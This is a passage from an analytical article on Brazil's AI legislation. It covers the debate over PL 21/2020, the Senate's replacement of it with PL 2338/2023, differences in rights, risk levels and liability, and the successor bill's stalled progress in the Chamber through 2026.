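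Most of the evidence came from policing. According to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung commentary, Brazilian police used face recognition to detain people in 2019, and about 90% of those whose skin colour was recorded had darker skin. That figure covers all recorded arrests, so it doesn't measure how often the software was wrong. Figueira and colleagues cite a more direct figure, that 80% of the people wrongly jailed through facial recognition in Rio de Janeiro were black, compared with about 56% of Brazil's population.

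Their broader criticism is that the bill took its principles from the OECD and its goals from economic policy, and included little about the inequality left by slavery and colonisation. They draw on two speakers at the Senate hearings of May 2022. Silvio Almeida, a lawyer and philosopher who became human rights minister in 2023, argued that calling technology neutral hides the political choices behind it. He gave the example of an AI system that selects university students. If it rewards what white children learn in private schools, it will disadvantage black students from public schools, even if it never uses race as a criterion. Tarcízio Silva, a communications researcher, said that believing technology is neutral lets people ignore race when they build and use these systems. He wanted an explicitly anti-racist law.

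Figueira and colleagues add that no indigenous leaders took part in the debate, and that the bill's references to "humanity" leave open whose idea of a good life counts. They are criticizing the bill's purpose more than its drafting, so rewording one article wouldn't have answered them. Sarlet and colleagues make a milder version of this criticism, arguing that Brazil shouldn't simply adopt principles designed for the countries leading in AI, because its needs are very different.

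The strongest defence of the neutrality principle is that no developer can guarantee a system free of bias, so a law can reasonably ask only for efforts to find and reduce it. The critics partly conceded this in their own proposals. Sarlet and colleagues redrafted the principle so that companies "must" take measures to prevent and mitigate harm, which still falls short of requiring a guarantee. The real disagreement was over whether those efforts should be compulsory, and on that point the bill's text plainly supports the critics.

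The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung commentary's claim that the substitute would have narrowed the LGPD's ban on discriminatory data processing and its right to information is more doubtful. Article 4 of the substitute required alignment with the LGPD, and under Brazil's general rules on legislation, a new law that adds provisions alongside older ones doesn't repeal them. Brazil has also ratified the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has constitutional rank there, so an ordinary statute couldn't override it. A company might still have argued in court that Congress now expected only mitigation, and its success would have depended on the judge.

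### The case for a light law

Canziani's main argument was that it was too early for detailed rules. In her final report, quoted by Figueira and colleagues, she warned that ignorance about a new technology can lead to "regulatory excesses" that discourage people from adopting it. She therefore left bans and the listing of high-risk uses to later laws, regulators or self-regulation. The risk was real, since detailed rules written in 2021 would have predated ChatGPT and might have locked in categories that soon made little sense.

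Patricia Peck Pinheiro, a technology lawyer in São Paulo, partly agreed. In *Contribuições para Regulação de Inteligência Artificial* (2022), she told the jurists' commission that rigid definitions and rules would quickly become obsolete or block development. But she thought that if open principles left each regulator to fill in the details in its own way and its own time, companies and the public wouldn't know what to expect. She proposed a hybrid, with risk levels set in statute and different bodies regulating specific questions. Her argument is awkward for supporters of the substitute, who had presented legal certainty as one of its main benefits.

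The bill's supporters had a stronger case for sector regulation. A health regulator knows how doctors use diagnostic tools, and a central bank knows how lenders assess borrowers, so each can spot risks that a general AI authority might miss. ICNL also accepted that voluntary codes and ordinary lawsuits could be enough for lower-risk systems, but it disagreed with supporters about systems that could seriously affect people's rights.

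Cost is another argument for a light law. Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size, so an audit that Google could easily afford might bankrupt a start-up. But lawmakers can adjust for that without giving up penalties. Under the European article on fines that Salomão and colleagues quoted, governments had to take particular account of small suppliers and start-ups. The substitute itself could also have burdened small firms. Sarlet and colleagues warned that its references to "good global practices" would force companies to follow, and choose between, the practices of nearly 200 countries, which would take an enormous staff.

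Large companies were prominent among the bill's backers. Frente Digital, a caucus in Congress that Canziani was leading by 2022, celebrated the Chamber's vote. Figueira and colleagues, citing the journalist Tatiana Dias, report that a think tank behind the caucus had gathered support for the bill from Google, Facebook and other big technology companies. One of the think tank's directors also headed an association representing Uber, the ride-hailing company 99 and the delivery company iFood. Figueira and colleagues go too far in saying the private sector formulated the bill, since their evidence concerns the campaign for Canziani's text, not Bismarck's drafting. The corporate support does suggest that small firms weren't the only ones expecting to benefit, though it doesn't make the arguments for the bill wrong.

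The supporters' best argument was probably that existing law already covered most of the harm. ABES and its allies had said so in 2021, and *Diretrizes e alternativas para o debate sobre o Marco Regulatório da Inteligência*, an undated open letter to legislators on the website of the Chamber of the Digital Economy, also emphasised that the laws in force were effective. Schreiber partly agreed. He told the commission that AI had not opened a gap in Brazil's liability law and that the general rules could, in principle, handle the new uses. But he thought this counted against the bill, because if the existing rules worked, Congress had no reason to add a clause that favoured fault.

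## How did the Senate replace the bill, and where does its successor stand?

The Senate held PL 21/2020 for almost three years and asked a group of jurists for a different text. On 10 December 2024 it approved a version of that text as PL 2338/2023, and PL 21/2020 lapsed the same day. The new bill went to the Chamber in March 2025, and deputies had not voted on it by 5 December 2026.

### The jurists' commission

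The Senate received PL 21/2020 on 3 February 2022, according to its official record of the bill's progress, *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020*. It grouped the bill with two of its own, PL 5051/2019 by Styvenson Valentim and PL 872/2021 by Veneziano Vital do Rêgo. Both were short and consisted mostly of principles, although Valentim's would also have limited AI to assisting human decisions and made a system's supervisor liable for harm.

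Two weeks later, on 17 February, Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco created a commission of 18 jurists to draft a substitute for all three. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur. Its members included Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil, which had criticised Bismarck's text.

The commission held public hearings and, in June 2022, an international seminar. It also took written submissions. Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) runs to roughly 900 pages, including about 300 pages of these submissions and a survey of AI regulators in 31 OECD countries. The jurists delivered it on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT launched, so their draft, like the Chamber's text, predates the debate on generative AI.

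The jurists wrote a new text partly because Pacheco had asked for one. In their covering letter, they also set two aims that the older bills barely addressed. They wanted to give rights to people whom AI already affected every day, for instance when they applied for credit or public benefits. They also wanted to create supervision that would make the law predictable for companies. They rejected the idea that Brazil had to choose between protecting rights and encouraging innovation.

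Those aims would have been hard to reach by amending PL 21/2020 one article at a time, because the parts of the jurists' design depend on each other. A company's duties vary with the risk of its system, so the law has to define the risks, and somebody has to check that companies classify their systems correctly. Everyone dealing with an AI system would have a right to information, and people significantly affected by one could also contest its decision and ask for human intervention. Companies would have to assess the impact of high-risk systems, and the assessments would go into a public database.

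The draft also addressed the complaint that the Chamber had treated discrimination too lightly. It defined direct and indirect discrimination, drawing on the Inter-American Convention against Racism, and gave people a specific right to have discriminatory bias corrected. The jurists called racism central to Brazil's inequalities and wrote that their proposal should not be a "legal transplant" of foreign rules.

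### From draft to bill

The jurists had labelled their draft a substitute for the three pending bills, so senators could have inserted it into PL 21/2020, which would have kept its number and Bismarck's name. Instead, Pacheco introduced a new bill, PL 2338/2023, in May 2023. Its 45 articles were taken largely from the draft.

In August 2023, at Pacheco's request, the Senate set up a temporary committee to examine all the AI bills together. Carlos Viana chaired it, and Eduardo Gomes, from the right-wing Liberal Party, was the rapporteur. In his June 2024 report, printed in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024), Gomes chose PL 2338/2023 as the base because it was the most comprehensive, with both general principles and specific rules. He described PL 21/2020 and four other bills as essentially statements of principle, and argued that PL 2338/2023 already covered most of their contents.

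Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-chair and a former astronaut and science minister, offered a complete alternative in 22 articles. Gomes adopted only its principles. He also rejected Valentim's idea of requiring that AI always play a supporting role in human decisions. He noted that some systems, such as the automatic controls in a digital camera, are meant to work without supervision, and that others, such as those that protect electrical networks, have to act faster than a person can.

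Gomes added rules on generative AI, including identifying marks on synthetic content, and a section on protecting workers. He gave sector regulators a larger role and small companies and start-ups easier terms. He also cut back the list of biometric systems that counted as high-risk. But he rejected Viana's proposal to remove the supervisor's power to update the lists of high-risk and banned systems, because new uses appear faster than Congress can legislate.

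The committee heard from Google, the banks' federation and the singer Marisa Monte, among others, at a single hearing in July 2024. It postponed its vote that month and didn't hold it until December. The left-wing news site Brasil de Fato reported that the national industry confederation, Google and Meta were still resisting the bill at the start of December. Gomes revised his report at least four times between July and the vote.

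In a late change, Gomes removed two references to "information integrity" at the opposition's request. An earlier version had made a system's possible threat to reliable information, free expression and the democratic process a factor in deciding whether it was high-risk. A critic of the change told Brasil de Fato that it watered down the text but might have little effect, since information integrity remained among the law's foundations.

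After the parties reached a deal, the committee approved the text on 5 December by symbolic vote, without counting individual votes. Gomes described the result as neither left-wing nor right-wing but "humanity's", according to Congresso em Foco. The Senate gave the bill urgent status the same day, and it reached the floor five days later. The Senate had spent far longer on the subject than the Chamber, but its last steps were almost as quick as the Chamber's.

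### What happened on 10 December 2024

Senators had proposed 45 more amendments for the floor vote. They withdrew 14, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. Party leaders also withdrew their requests to vote on particular amendments separately. The Senate then approved the committee's substitute. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* lists four senators who opposed the substitute: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta.

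That approval made PL 21/2020 *prejudicada*, meaning it lapsed because the Senate had already decided the same matter through another bill. Six other bills lapsed with it, including Valentim's and Vital do Rêgo's. Senators did not vote separately on the Chamber's text, so there is no record of how many would have supported it.

### Why the choice of bill mattered

Under Article 65 of Brazil's constitution, an amended bill goes back to the house where it began. That house makes the final decision on the bill's content by accepting or refusing the changes, but it can't write new ones.

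If the Senate had put the jurists' text into PL 21/2020, the bill would have returned to the Chamber, where deputies could have refused the Senate's version and sent Canziani's ten articles to the president. PL 2338/2023 began in the Senate, so senators will decide on any changes the Chamber makes. If deputies remove the fines, for example, senators can restore them and send the bill to the president. Senate rules treat a substitute from the Chamber as a series of amendments, so senators can also accept some of its articles and refuse others.

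This advantage has limits. Deputies can reject the whole bill, which would end it, or simply not vote.

Pacheco may have wanted the Senate to have the last word, though this is an inference. Gomes said he preferred PL 2338/2023 for its breadth, but that doesn't explain why the text needed a new bill, since it could have been added to PL 21/2020 as a substitute. Wanting the last word doesn't fully explain it either. PL 5051/2019 had also begun in the Senate and would have given senators the same power, but a new bill made Pacheco the author.

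### The two bills compared

| Subject | PL 21/2020, as the Chamber passed it | PL 2338/2023, as the Senate passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rights | Clear information in three situations, within the limits of trade secrets | Information and correction of discriminatory bias; for high-risk systems, also an explanation, a way to contest decisions and human review |
| Risk levels | None defined; regulators judge each case | Excessive risk, which is banned, and high risk, which brings stricter duties |
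| Banned uses | None | Include weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, crime prediction about individuals and social scoring by government |
| Impact assessment | None | Compulsory for high-risk systems |
| Supervisor | Existing sector regulators | A national system of regulators, coordinated by the data protection authority |
| Fines | None | Up to 50 million reais per violation |
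| Liability | Fault-based by default, with exceptions for consumers and public services | Existing civil and consumer law, with help for victims who can't prove their case |

In an article on the Senate's vote, Vilela counts four levels of risk, adding medium and low to the two in the table. The heaviest duties fall on the top two. Gomes's report gives spellcheckers, antivirus programs, spam filters and most video games as examples of systems at the bottom. Systems that select students or decide who gets public benefits are at the other end.

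The principles were the part of PL 21/2020 that survived most clearly. Gomes wrote that his text incorporated them. He found that all the general bills agreed on transparency, safety, human rights and freedom from discriminatory bias, and that they also valued innovation and free enterprise. These principles are so common in AI policy, though, that his text would probably have included them without PL 21/2020.

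Canziani's preference for sector regulation also survived in altered form. Health and banking regulators would keep authority over AI in their fields, but they would belong to a national system (SIA, in its Portuguese initials) that would make and enforce the rules. Codes of good practice remain too. In the jurists' draft, following one counted as a sign of good faith.

In some respects PL 2338/2023 is closer to Bismarck's original text than to the version the Chamber passed. It again defines AI agents (those who develop, distribute and apply AI systems) and again mentions workers' protection. It also makes an impact assessment compulsory for high-risk systems, whereas the report in Bismarck's bill was largely optional. These similarities don't show that senators borrowed from Bismarck. On impact assessments, the jurists cited American and European experience.

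Copyright is where the Senate moved furthest from the Chamber's position. The jurists narrowed the substitute's exception for AI training mainly to research, journalism, museums, archives and libraries. During the Senate debate, artists led by the producer Paula Lavigne lobbied Pacheco for protection, and the bill now before the Chamber would make AI developers pay rights holders (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*).

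### Liability after the rewriting

The Senate dropped both rules that the jurists had proposed in place of the clause civil lawyers criticised in 2021. The first would have made companies strictly liable for harm from high-risk or banned systems. The second would have presumed companies at fault for harm from other systems unless they proved otherwise.

*A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* (Mulholland, 2026) quotes the articles now before Congress. Article 35 leaves consumer cases to the Consumer Protection Code, and Article 36 leaves most others to the Civil Code. When choosing between fault-based and strict liability, a court must consider how autonomous the system is and how much risk it poses. Article 37 requires the judge to shift the burden of proof when the victim is at a serious disadvantage or when the way the system works makes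 proof excessively difficult.

Under the Chamber's text, Ana, the job applicant whom face-matching software confuses with a fraudster, would by default have had to prove that the employer or the software company was negligent. The jurists' draft classed recruitment systems as high-risk, so she wouldn't have had to prove fault, but each company would have been liable only in proportion to its part in the harm. That limit resembles the "effective participation" wording that critics had attacked in the substitute. Under the Senate's text, Ana could argue that the risk justifies strict liability. If the court disagreed, she could still ask the judge to make the companies prove that they had been careful.

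Mulholland, who had urged the jurists to choose strict liability, calls the Senate's version a step backwards. She argues that it mostly repeats existing law and gives courts too little help with systems whose workings nobody can reconstruct. In such cases, she says, courts should ask how likely a system's design was to produce that kind of harm, whether its makers could have foreseen it, and how much each company contributed. But the Senate's reliance on general rules is close to what Anderson Schreiber recommended to the jurists in 2022. Ana would be better off under the Senate's version than under the Chamber's, but she couldn't know before suing which standard the court would apply.

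### The successor in the Chamber

The Senate sent PL 2338/2023 to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. In May the Chamber set up a special committee to review the bill. The committee elected Canziani, who had written the earlier text that lapsed in the Senate, as its chair. The rapporteur is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a member of the centre-right party Progressistas from the north-eastern state of Paraíba.

The industry federation of Minas Gerais, FIEMG (2025), wrote in a study of the Senate's text that the lack of a specific AI law was creating legal uncertainty. It wanted clear rules that would encourage innovation without endangering safety or fundamental rights.

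Ribeiro was still working on his report more than a year after the committee began. PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026) reports that he argued for a "living law" on AI at a conference in Lisbon in early June 2026. The phrase seems to mean rules that can change with the technology. Canziani used that argument in 2021 to support a law of principles, and Gomes used it to support letting the supervisor update the risk lists.

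On 9 June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote, saying that the text wasn't ready and that the bill would advance only after talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Article 65 probably explains why he wanted the talks first. Without a deal, deputies could spend months rewriting the bill only for senators to undo their changes.

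A week later Ribeiro asked Congress to prioritise a separate bill on incentives for data centres and ruled out including the incentives in the AI bill (Sobreira, 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*).

By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described a regulatory vacuum for companies, while election campaigns already faced strict requirements from the Superior Electoral Court. At a debate in August, specialists and government representatives called for AI rules that protect journalism and authors without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

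On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). After the elections, deputies turned first to other technology legislation. On 3 December they approved a separate bill on competition in digital markets, which large technology companies dominate, according to Brasil de Fato's *Câmara aprova projeto para regular concorrência em mercados digitais* (2026).

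Congress's working year ends on 22 December, and the deputies' term ends on 31 January 2027. PL 2338/2023 won't lapse when the term ends, because the Chamber's rules exempt Senate bills from the usual shelving of unfinished business. But special committees end with the term. If deputies don't vote before then, the next Chamber, without Bismarck, will have to form a new committee or take the bill straight to the floor. Any changes it makes will go back to the Senate.
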